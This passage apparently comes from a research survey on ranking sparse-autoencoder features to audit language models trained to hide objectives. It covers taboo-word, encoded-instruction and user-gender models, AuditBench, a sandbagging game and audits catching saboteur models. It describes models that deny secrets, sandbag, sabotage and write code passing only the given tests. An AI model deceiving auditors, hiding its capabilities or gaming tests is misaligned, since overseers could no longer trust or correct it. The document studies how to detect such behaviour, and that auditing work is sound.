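The choice of reference text can decide which features reach a shortlist. Suppose a feature responds to an assistant offering further help, and fires once in 200 tokens of chat but only once in a million tokens of web pages. Its weight is $\ln 200 = 5.3$ with chat statistics and $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$ with web statistics, so the same activation scores 2.6 times as high with web statistics. Web statistics also raise the scores of all other features that are common in chat and rare elsewhere, even though the penalty is supposed to push such generic features down the list.

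Most published scores carry this risk. For Llama, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* measured density on web pages. Casademunt and colleagues measured it on the Pile but read features partly on Qwen's control tokens, which should be almost absent from the Pile. A feature that responds only to those tokens would have a density and an average activation near zero. Its weight would be close to the maximum, about 15.4 if it fired once in 5 million tokens, and subtracting the average would change almost nothing.

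Chat text is a better reference for an audit of a chatbot, but density averaged over all chat tokens can still mislead at the assistant tag. A feature might fire on one token of the tag in every conversation and nowhere else. If there are 400 tokens of conversation for each tag, its density is 0.25% and its weight is 6.0, so it looks fairly distinctive. Measured only at that token, its density is 100% and its weight is 0. An auditor who ranks features at the tag should measure density there too.

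Chat text can also hide what the auditor is looking for, depending on who wrote it:

| Reference corpus | Features with low weights | Generic or hidden behaviour that keeps a high weight |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Common words and grammar | Ordinary chatbot habits and the hidden behaviour |
| Replies by other chatbots | The same, plus ordinary chatbot habits | Hidden behaviour that is unusual for a chatbot |
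| The audited model's own replies | The same, plus anything this model does constantly | Hidden behaviour that appears only on some prompts |

Using the model's own replies has the same drawback as subtracting ordinary prompts, so replies by other chatbots look like the best default. If the audited model flatters everyone, some of those chatbots may flatter users too. That would lower a flattery feature's weight, but probably not by much, because the logarithm changes slowly.

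### Are very dense features noise?

Caps and penalties both rest on the assumption that features firing on a large share of tokens are of little use. Some researchers have suspected that such features are by-products of SAE training and don't correspond to anything in the model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them carry real information. They define a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, and mostly study SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

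Their main experiment tested where dense features come from. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma, found the directions that its dense features span, and deleted those directions from the model's vectors. A new SAE trained on the edited vectors learned almost no dense features. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

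So the cause lies in the model's vectors. That doesn't make the features meaningful, because an SAE can respond to something real in the vectors and still divide it up arbitrarily. Delisle and Tan found features that rebuild massive activations. Those features would presumably also vanish if someone deleted the direction they rebuild, yet each training run learned a different set of them.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense features tend to come in opposite pairs. They scored each feature by

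$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\big(W_{\text{enc},i}, W_{\text{enc},j}\big)\,\cos\big(W_{\text{dec},i}, W_{\text{dec},j}\big)$$

which is close to 1 when some other feature points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can go either way. An auditor who sees only one of a pair could mistake a shift along a single scale for the appearance of a new concept, so it makes sense to merge the pair into one signed value before ranking.

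Sun and colleagues then sorted dense features by what they track. Some follow the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. Some promote or suppress words that start with a particular letter. Of the 100 tokens that one such feature affected most, 98 begin with R. Others follow parts of speech. One pair near the output correlates with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and deleting the pair lowers that uncertainty.

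These functions are real, and Sun and colleagues may be right that dense features aren't noise. But almost none of these functions would help an auditor find a hidden objective, so an auditor can reasonably leave most dense features off a shortlist.

The most important exception may be what the researchers call context-binding features, which seem to track the current topic of a text and change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair at layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When the researchers steered with pairs like this, Gemma's continuations moved towards the topic that the feature had marked earlier in the same passage. A language model then judged which of the two features each continuation matched. For the strongest pairs, it called only 2% to 5% of continuations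 unclear when it saw examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages.

A label for such a feature would be nearly useless, because a label only works if the feature means the same thing everywhere. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these features might instead have one general meaning that is hard to put into words. Either way, an auditor could interpret them only by reading where they switch on and off within a single conversation.

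Some features that matter to an audit are dense because the behaviour is constant. If an auditor measured density on role-play transcripts, for example, even a 20% cap would remove Danilov and colleagues' feature 133, which stays active through stretches of a character's speech. Ranking dense features separately, by how far they have moved from their usual averages, would keep them in the audit without letting them crowd out the other features.

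## What shortlists have given auditors

A ranking is worth using in an audit only if auditors who see the shortlist find more than auditors who don't. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams in the original auditing game identified the hidden objective, but the teams had various tools, so their success doesn't show how much any single tool contributed. Later experiments compared an auditor's results on the same task with and without a list of features.

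### Three models with secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. The researchers trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying they had it.

The taboo model gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag", depending on the version) but never says it. It learned from 300 conversations in which a user tries to guess the word, none of which contain the word. The side-constraint model receives a question along with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, which might be to answer as a telegram, without revealing what it says. The gender model answers every question as if the user were a woman or, in a second version, a man. For example, the first version learned to answer a question about the user's daily iron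 needs with the 18 mg recommended for most women, and the second with the 8 mg recommended for men.

A smaller model served as the auditor, to simulate a future in which auditors are weaker than the systems they audit. It was given one prompt, one reply and the kind of secret to look for. The researchers ranked features by average activation with the density penalty, then showed the auditor either the features' labels or, for each feature, the tokens in the model's vocabulary whose vectors are most similar to the feature's direction.

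| | Taboo | Side constraint | User gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Layer | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| Tokens read | Assistant tag | The encoded instruction | First-person pronouns in the user's message |
| Features on the shortlist | 50 | Up to 5 per token | 200 |
| Similar tokens per feature | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Auditor | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
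| Guesses | 1 | 5 | 1 (male or female) |

The choice of tokens already uses some knowledge of the secret. Someone who didn't suspect that the secret concerned the user's gender would have no reason to read features at the word "my". The researchers also chose the two Gemma layers by trying several. For Llama they had to use layer 50, the only layer with a public dictionary.

Long lists overwhelmed the small auditors, so the researchers split the work into stages. For the gender model, the auditor went through the 200 features in batches of 50, kept those explicitly linked to either gender, and then guessed. For the side constraint, it went through the encoded text one token at a time. It threw out fragments, guessed English words from what was left, removed words related to the visible conversation, and assembled an instruction from the rest.

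### Results on ordinary prompts

The first tests used prompts such as "Hint me." or a question about posture at a desk. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the taboo and gender models. For the side constraint, it gives GPT-4's similarity score, out of 100, for the best of the five guesses.

| Evidence added to the transcript | Taboo | Side constraint | User gender |
|---|---|---|---|
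| None | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Feature labels | 62.4 | 19.9 | **85.4** |
| Similar tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |
| Feature labels from the untuned model | 19.0 | 6.0 | 50.0 |
| Similar tokens from the untuned model | 8.9 | 14.2 | 42.4 |
| Best method without an SAE | **85.1** | **48.8** | 68.2 |

Five of the six shortlists from the secret-keeping models improved on the transcript alone. None of the six from the untuned models did, so the useful evidence came from what training had added. (The one small exception in the experiment didn't involve an SAE. Comparing the untuned Llama's vectors directly with its vocabulary raised the side-constraint score from 23.7 to 27.4, because Llama can already decode some Base64.)

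On the taboo model, the untuned lists cut the auditor's success from 42.1% to as little as 8.9%. The auditor's instructions probably contributed. One prompt for token evidence included the claim that the tokens "often represent the exact secret word itself", and the prompts for other methods followed the same pattern. The success of an auditor that trusts its list depends on how good the list is, which nobody can confirm beforehand in a real audit.

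The gender result is the most convincing of the three. The researchers wrote questions for which the user's gender rarely matters, and the auditor performed close to chance with the transcript alone. With feature labels, its accuracy rose to 85.4%.

The other two gains partly reflect how weak the auditors were. In one published example, the taboo model's clue was that the word is both a metal and a colour, resists rust, and interested alchemists. A stronger auditor would guess "gold" from that without seeing any features. For the side constraint, the researchers picked Llama 3.1 8B as auditor because it can't decode Base64, and an auditor that could decode it wouldn't need a shortlist.

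The auditor's shortlist for the same taboo example contains 50 features taken from the assistant tag, before the model has written its clue. Five of their labels mention gold, and the highest of these ranks third. The top label is about technical discussions of artificial intelligence, and others mention apologies, yellow fever, platinum, bots and web links. Knowing that the answer is a single word helps a great deal here.

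*Eliciting Secret Knowledge* concludes that similar tokens are better evidence than labels for all three models, but in its own figures labels did better for the gender model (85.4%, against 57.6% for tokens). Tokens suit a secret that consists of particular words, but they may mislead when the secret is about gender. The logit lens, which converts a middle-layer vector directly into predicted words, returned words for both genders on these models, and the researchers suspect that the model represents the two in closely related ways. The tokens nearest to a feature for women might likewise include some for men, while its label would name only women.

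The last row of the table covers the logit lens and direct comparison with the vocabulary, which need no SAE and no ranking of features. The better of the two matched the SAE shortlists on the taboo model and beat them by almost 14 points on the side constraint. The SAE shortlists had a clear advantage only on gender.

The side-constraint examples suggest why the SAE lagged there. A few features fired strongly, often on the token that completed an encoded word, so the evidence was clear. But a word in the instruction was missing from that evidence if the dictionary had no feature for it, and the labels of the features it did have were often too broad to recover the exact wording.

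### Demanding the secret directly

In the second set of tests, the researchers demanded the secret in their prompts, for instance by posing as a developer who needed it for a bug report, and the models mostly refused. The researchers compared the shortlists with two methods that only sample text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and the model finishes it. For the gender model, the chosen opening ended with "The gender I've concluded for you is:". In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next line after an opening such as "For your information, I am:".

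| Evidence added to the transcript | Taboo | Side constraint | User gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Feature labels | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Similar tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | **7.2** | **96.8** | **97.7** |

Both sampling methods scored above 95 on two of the models, well ahead of any shortlist.

No method worked on the taboo model. The model can refuse a request without representing the word "gold", so there is often nothing about gold at the assistant tag for an SAE to find. Prefilling failed because training strongly suppressed the English word. When the researchers used the same opening but asked for the word in another language, the model revealed it far more often.

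Labels did about as well on the gender model with these prompts as with ordinary ones. The features come from the user's pronouns, which the model processes before it starts to reply, so a refusal can't remove them. An auditor who expects refusals therefore has a reason to look at the user's message as well as the assistant's turn.

The sampling methods benefited from a selection step that an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't repeat. For the gender model, the researchers tried ten openings on a validation set, with success rates from 45% to 88%, and kept the best. But an auditor can try ten openings quickly and without the model's weights, which outside auditors rarely get. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches on ordinary prompts.

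In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the taboo and gender models only on data connected with their secrets. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box methods, which read a model's internals, look unrealistically good on the taboo model. To correct this, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat for the later version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* found the same bias in activations in other model organisms.

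### Shortlists without a target

Unlike the auditors in those experiments, the *AuditBench* investigator didn't know what kind of answer to give. Its SAE tool, which lists the most active features on 50 generic prompts, gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 discard the features it judged low-level or syntactic, then score how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4.

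Before filtering, the tool keeps 50 features per token, about two-fifths of the features that fire in the Llama dictionary. With prompts of 40 tokens each, this would produce 100,000 entries. The tool ranks features by raw activation, with no density penalty or comparison with the original Llama, so many of those entries would appear for any Llama model given the same prompts.

The theme filter removes noise, but it can also remove a single informative feature whose neighbours are unrelated. It could easily discard a feature like 30277, whose ordinary label would have been about chemistry.

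Sheshadri and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold by trying eleven values on 12 of the 56 models. A second language model, which was told the true behaviour, judged whether the remaining features indicated it. Lower thresholds let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

They then ran the investigator 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. In every run, the investigator could also chat freely with the model.

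| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | **58.0%** |
| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the answers. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. Most of the tools' advantage came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit, particularly if they had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Extra tools often made the investigator worse on those models.

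White-box tools did help on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five such tools raised the success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. But the largest gains came from steering and from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

The paper's best example of a useful SAE shortlist also comes from that group, from a model that expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The shortlist contained features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. In the latest results, the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE tool and in 1 of 16 without it. An earlier version of the paper reported 3 and 0.

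The mechanism is believable, since the features pointed to the right subject and the investigator followed them up. The size of the effect is much less certain. Chance could easily account for the difference between 3 and 8 successes in 16 runs. The authors also picked this case from 56 models, and the model was one of the 12 they had used to tune the filter. In the earlier version, other tools did better on this model, with activation oracles succeeding 14 times and user persona sampling with generated prompts succeeding every time.

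### Why good evidence didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often did not help in a full audit. The paper gives three reasons for this.

One explanation is that investigators underuse good tools, typically sampling user messages only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary chat. Underuse can't explain much about the SAE tool, because it takes no input and returns the same precomputed features for a given model, so calling it more often would add nothing.

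Distraction is a more likely explanation. The clearest numbers come from the tool that supplies summaries of test conversations. The investigator recognised the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with the summaries, because it relied on them and explored less. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with SAE lists, which contain many features and no indication of which ones matter.

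The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model in the benchmark cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Its shortlist included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is an excellent clue for someone who already knows about the cheating. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding in response and never discovered the cheating.

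A stronger investigator might have learned more from the same list. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave white-box tools to a more capable agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task. The agent saw a transcript in which a model behaved unexpectedly, and had to estimate the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The researchers knew the answer because they had made the edit and sampled the model again.

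Some agents could also query the model's activations five times, through an SAE, an activation oracle or another tool that describes activations in words. None of these agents beat the ones that only read the transcript. This held for two audited models and three families of agent, even after attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. They almost never described one as causing the other, which was what the agent needed to know.

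This is a different problem from finding a hidden behaviour, because the agent is given the behaviour at the start. The result still weakens the idea that SAE tools in *AuditBench* failed only because Haiku was too small to use them.

### The sandbagging game

Human auditors have also faced models built to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give any of the five odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion.

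The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models as sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game. Both teams tried them together afterwards, when everyone knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues list SAEs among the methods that showed promise, but found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won with them. They also warn that success after the game is weak evidence that a method would have worked during it. Someone who already knows which models are sandbagging can search a shortlist for features that fit, and will probably find some if the dictionary is large enough.

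The honest models with odd habits would be a severe test for any ranking that compares a model with its untuned original, because training a model to use double negatives changes its features too. Double negatives similarly caused false positives in the probes during the game.

The most effective method was to train a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored its full performance on that test and didn't involve reading features. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

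### Audits before release

Anthropic uses automated agents to help audit its models before release. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that these agents uncovered hidden goals in tests and assisted with audits of models such as Claude 4. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the company's whole audit process on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal themselves, so they were easier to catch than most of the model organisms above. Because the study tested the process as a whole, it doesn't show whether a feature shortlist would have made any difference.

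White-box tools also feature in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work there, write that the company often uses tools like those they tested. They cite conclusions from recent cards, such as "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior".

A claim like this is hard to check because it concerns what the model represented internally, and no ground truth exists. It also tends to imply a cause. If a card reports that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate, the reader will infer that the model would otherwise have respected the check. Karvonen and colleagues think such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence until an experiment supports them, such as changing the prompt and rerunning the model.

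Unlike *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* and *AuditBench*, most of the case studies also don't report what an auditor would have concluded from the transcript alone, so a reader can't tell whether the tools revealed something new or confirmed what was already visible. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations state which findings appear in the transcript and which came only from the model's activations.

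## Telling a real lead from a false one

A feature near the top of a shortlist may be a false lead. It may track a word or format that differs between the two conditions, rather than the behaviour under audit. It may show a large difference only by chance, since a dictionary contains tens of thousands of features. Or it may fire whenever the behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. Each problem needs its own check, and a feature can pass one check and fail the others.

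### Words and formats

Suppose a model's evasive replies often begin with "That's a great question". A feature for that phrase will separate evasive replies from frank ones, and collecting more replies won't fix the problem. The auditor can instead write two versions of each reply, one that stays evasive but drops the phrase and one that keeps the phrase but answers frankly. A feature for evasion should fire only on the first version, and a feature for the phrase should fire only on the second.

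Wang and colleagues used rewrites like these to test whether their chunk dictionaries detect backtracking, planning and three other kinds of reasoning. They fixed each feature and its detection threshold before the test, so they couldn't adjust a threshold until a favoured feature passed. They also ranked each feature by its firing rate on the target relation minus its highest rate on any other relation or on ordinary text. This rule gives a score near zero to a feature that fires on all careful argument, even if it never fires on ordinary text.

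AI agents have had mixed success with such controls. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave agents a concept and asked them to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, using test texts they wrote themselves. Claude Opus 5 found a candidate for "cat" whose activation reached 32.9 on sentences about cats, but also 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detects the letters and rejected it. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for reports of clinical symptoms. It wrote the right control, a patient history with no symptoms in it, but dismissed its candidate's activation of 70.3 on that text as negligible and chose the feature.

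Contrasts for reasoning are especially prone to this problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that inserting a few tokens could activate many supposed reasoning features. The paper suggests that when a behaviour nearly always comes with a particular word, a sparse dictionary can represent the word with one feature, but the pressure towards sparsity suppresses the rest of the behaviour, which may be spread over many directions.

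A feature like this can also pass a careless steering test, because amplifying it makes the model write the cue word more often, and a judge who looks for such words will conclude that the model is reasoning more. It is safer to measure something the words alone can't produce, such as accuracy on maths problems, as He and colleagues did.

### Three groups of replies

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* is a useful worked case because it applies several of these checks to one shortlist. It looks at how small chat models answer introspective questions, such as "What fascinates you?". Qwen3-1.7B tends to answer in the vocabulary of philosophy of mind. The researchers collected 100 replies to each of 20 introspective questions and 20 practical requests, such as recipes and car maintenance. They then picked eight nouns that were common in the introspective replies and almost absent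 from the practical ones, including "consciousness", "reality" and "meaning", and sorted the replies into three groups:

| Group | Prompt | Target vocabulary | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Introspective | At least one of the eight nouns | 1,633 |
| B | Introspective | None | 367 |
| C | Practical (controls) | None | 1,994 |

A comparison of A with C alone would promote features for anything that separates a question about feelings from a request for soup. Group B answers the same kind of question as A, so comparing A with B removes much of that. The researchers averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a reply, then over each group. Write $g_i^{B}$ for feature $i$'s average in A minus its average in B, and $g_i^{C}$ for its average in A minus its average in C. The score combines the two comparisons:

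$$s_i = \frac{z(g_i^{B}) + z(g_i^{C})}{2}$$

Here $z$ is a feature's difference minus the mean difference across all features in the dictionary, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A high $z$ means that the feature's difference is unusually large compared with other features'. It doesn't show that the difference is consistent from reply to reply, which Cohen's d measures.

Averaging the two comparisons also lets a strong result in one make up for a weak result in the other. A feature with values of 0 against B and 20 against C scores 10 and outranks a feature with 8 against both. Ranking by the smaller of the two values would prevent this.

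Adding the third group doesn't rule out vocabulary as the explanation, because the researchers used vocabulary to separate A from B. A feature that detects the word "consciousness" will pass both comparisons. That is acceptable in a study of vocabulary, but an auditor who sorted replies into "deceptive" and "honest" by keyword would get a shortlist of keyword detectors. Group B might also contain more replies to some questions than to others. Comparing replies to the same question would remove that difference.

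### The largest of thousands of differences

Even if none of the 65,536 features in a dictionary really differs between two conditions, the largest measured difference will typically be about 4.3 standard errors above zero, assuming the differences are independent and normally distributed. For a single feature chosen in advance, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

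The concealment study dealt with this by using a Bonferroni threshold. A permutation test is an alternative that doesn't assume a bell curve and that allows for features that rise and fall together:

1. Compute the difference for every feature and note the largest, $M$.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the replies, recompute every difference, and note the new largest, $M_b$.
3. Repeat this $P$ times.
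4. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge M\}}{1 + P}$$

The steering-grid researchers ran 200 permutations on the difference between A and C. The largest difference in the shuffled data averaged 1.43, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 3.34. In the real data it was 31.55. No shuffle reached that value, so $p$ is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

The shuffles also provide a threshold for individual features, since few chance maxima exceed 3.34. The top-ranked feature, 29108, is well above this threshold, with a difference of 11.87. The feature with the difference of 31.55 is only 15th in the study's ranking, so the choice of score matters a lot even among features that pass.

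The researchers used raw differences here instead of $z$ because shuffling shrinks both the differences and the standard deviation that $z$ divides by. The largest $z$ from the shuffled data can therefore exceed the largest from the real data.

This test was easy to pass because replies about consciousness and replies about tomato soup are bound to activate some different features. The comparison between A and B is more demanding, but the published test doesn't cover it. The researchers also shuffled the labels of individual replies, which makes the chance differences too small because the 100 replies to one question resemble each other. Shuffling the labels of whole questions would give a fairer range of chance differences.

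An auditor with matched pairs can instead swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. This requires enough pairs, since five allow only 32 arrangements and the p-value then can't fall below about 3%.

A bootstrap tests whether a different sample of replies would have produced the same shortlist. The researchers drew new groups of the original sizes from A, B and C, with replacement, and ranked the features again. They did this 500 times. All twelve of the features they highlight made the top 50 every time, but some of their positions moved considerably:

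| Feature | Label | 95% range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 29108 | Philosophy of mind | 1 to 2 |
| 26221 | AI self-disclaimer | 8 to 17 |
| 4405 | Wonder and the cosmos | 3 to 22 |

An auditor who read only the top ten features could easily have missed feature 26221, which became the study's main example. The bootstrap also resampled replies rather than questions, so it shows little about whether a different set of 20 questions would give the same list. A feature that tracks the wrong thing will pass both tests if it does so consistently.

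### Steering a feature at several strengths

To test whether a feature causes a behaviour, researchers usually steer it once, at a typical strength. The steering-grid study used a range of strengths. For feature 26221, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", the researchers asked Qwen eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 replies to each question at every strength. For scale, the average vector length was about 1,577.

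| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | **87.5%** | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of vocabulary, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Replies with intact text | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature to +500 removes the disclaimers, which would be unexpected if the feature simply caused them. The model instead starts writing in a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". The study concludes that the label describes the direction's effect at ordinary strengths, and that amplifying the direction produces a different effect.

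The other two rows of the table make this less convincing. At +500, only 12 of the 96 replies avoid repeated phrases and use a reasonably varied vocabulary. At +1000 none do, so the fall to 0% mostly reflects text that has broken down. The researchers acknowledge the problem at +500, and this feature doesn't count as a switch of voice under their pre-registered rule. When they applied the rule to all 50 top-ranked features, it flagged one, which they rejected after reading the text.

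Feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar label, is a cleaner example. Suppressing it at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% of replies to 61.1% and raised the share of replies in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed as varied as before, and 88.9% of the replies were intact. One clear example shows that a switch can happen, but not how often labels mislead in this way.

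An auditor also needs a good test for broken text. The study's standard detector looks for repeated words, long runs of one character and very short replies. It classed none of the Qwen replies at +500 as broken, because they repeated whole phrases instead. Measuring vocabulary variety caught the problem.

### Comparing with random directions

Any large enough push can change a model's output, so a steering result needs a control that pushes equally hard in a random direction. The steering-grid experiment included this control when features 29108, 26221 and 4405 were suppressed together. Suppressing one of them at −500 left answers to practical requests intact. With all three suppressed, some recipes kept their usual layout but were filled with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

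Such placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the model's vectors by about the same amount. The team also suppressed five unrelated sets of three features, and none of the 360 resulting replies contained placeholders.

Random directions were not harmless in Qwen, though. They reduced the variety of vocabulary to 0.65 of normal, not much better than the 0.56 for joint suppression, and the standard detector flagged more of their replies (8.5% against 4.2%). The features and the random directions did different kinds of damage. The contrast was clearer in the other two models:

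| Model and change | Practical replies flagged as broken | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, three features amplified | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three features suppressed | 20.8% | 0% |

In Llama, suppressing one feature with the same total force broke 12.5% of replies and reduced vocabulary about as much as suppressing all three. Much of the joint effect there may therefore come from the greater total force. The Qwen result is still a warning to auditors who steer features one at a time, because a feature can appear to do nothing when others make up for its absence. Auditors may not be able to guess that role from its label, since they would not expect a feature for wonder, for example, to matter to a soup recipe.

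### Whether a high rank predicts an effect

Tan and colleagues scored each feature their agents chose in three ways. *Rank* compares the feature's average position in the dictionary, on texts about the concept, with that of a feature chosen by experts, and 100 means the two are level. *Selectivity* rescales AUROC so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 100. For *steering*, GPT-4o rated how strongly the output expressed the concept, and the researchers subtracted the rating for no steering or for a random direction, whichever was higher. The table shows averages over 20 concepts.

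| Who chose the features | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |

The four agents' features steered about equally well despite large differences in rank. They were nearly as selective as the experts' features but only about half as effective under steering. Some of that gap may be because the researchers adjusted steering strengths to limit broken text for the agents' features but not for the experts'.

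The Portuguese task is the clearest case of a low-ranked feature with a strong effect. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that scored 88.8 on steering, against 85.0 for the experts' choice, but only 3.97 on rank. The rank score is

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the agent's and experts' features. A score of 3.97 means that $r_f$ is about 49 times $r_{\text{exp}}$. Since no position can be better than 1, Sol's feature averaged 49th place at best, and a top-20 list sorted by average position would have left it out.

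Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compared rankings more directly, using models that control robots. One ranking used average activation over a whole task, and another used average activation near key events, such as grasping or releasing an object. The third looked for activation that spiked or shifted at those events, after subtracting the average around them. The team found the events from the movement of the robot's arm, without using the features. They then switched off the top features one at a time and measured the change in the robot's success rate, in percentage points:

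| Ranking | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language part | $\pi_{0.5}$, action part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at events | **−19.2** | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| Average near events | −4.2 | 0 to −2.2 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Average over the task | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Random active features | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the features with the highest average activation mattered only slightly more than random ones. Ranking features by how much they changed at events found much more important ones, and shared only about 5% of its top choices with either ranking by average. In a language model, the equivalent would be to compare the tokens where a behaviour occurs with the tokens around them, which requires knowing where it occurs.

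This advantage isn't general. In $\pi_{0.5}$, critical features appeared in the action part under every ranking, but never in the vision-language part. Switching off a strongly active feature also changes the model's vector more than switching off a weak one, which may explain some of the collapse. When the team switched off features chosen for particular events, success fell about as much on other tasks, so a feature can be causal without being specific to the behaviour that led an auditor to it.

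*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes language model features that detect something in the input from those that change the output. It scores each feature using the 20 vocabulary tokens that best match the feature's direction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The *output score* is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the list's most favoured token, adjusted slightly for that token's rank among the model's predictions.

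Few features in Gemma 2 have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair. Ranking by activation can promote either kind of feature because it doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output.

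Arad and colleagues improved steering by removing features with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold gain on a standard benchmark over another team's published results. The gain over their own unfiltered features was smaller, with the score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

The output score is less useful for audits than for steering towards a topic. Features between about half and two-thirds of the way through the model tended to score low on both measures. The public Llama 3.3 70B dictionary uses activations from layer 50 of 80, which is in that range, although Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma. A feature for evasion might also get a low output score because it changes the whole reply without favouring any particular next word.

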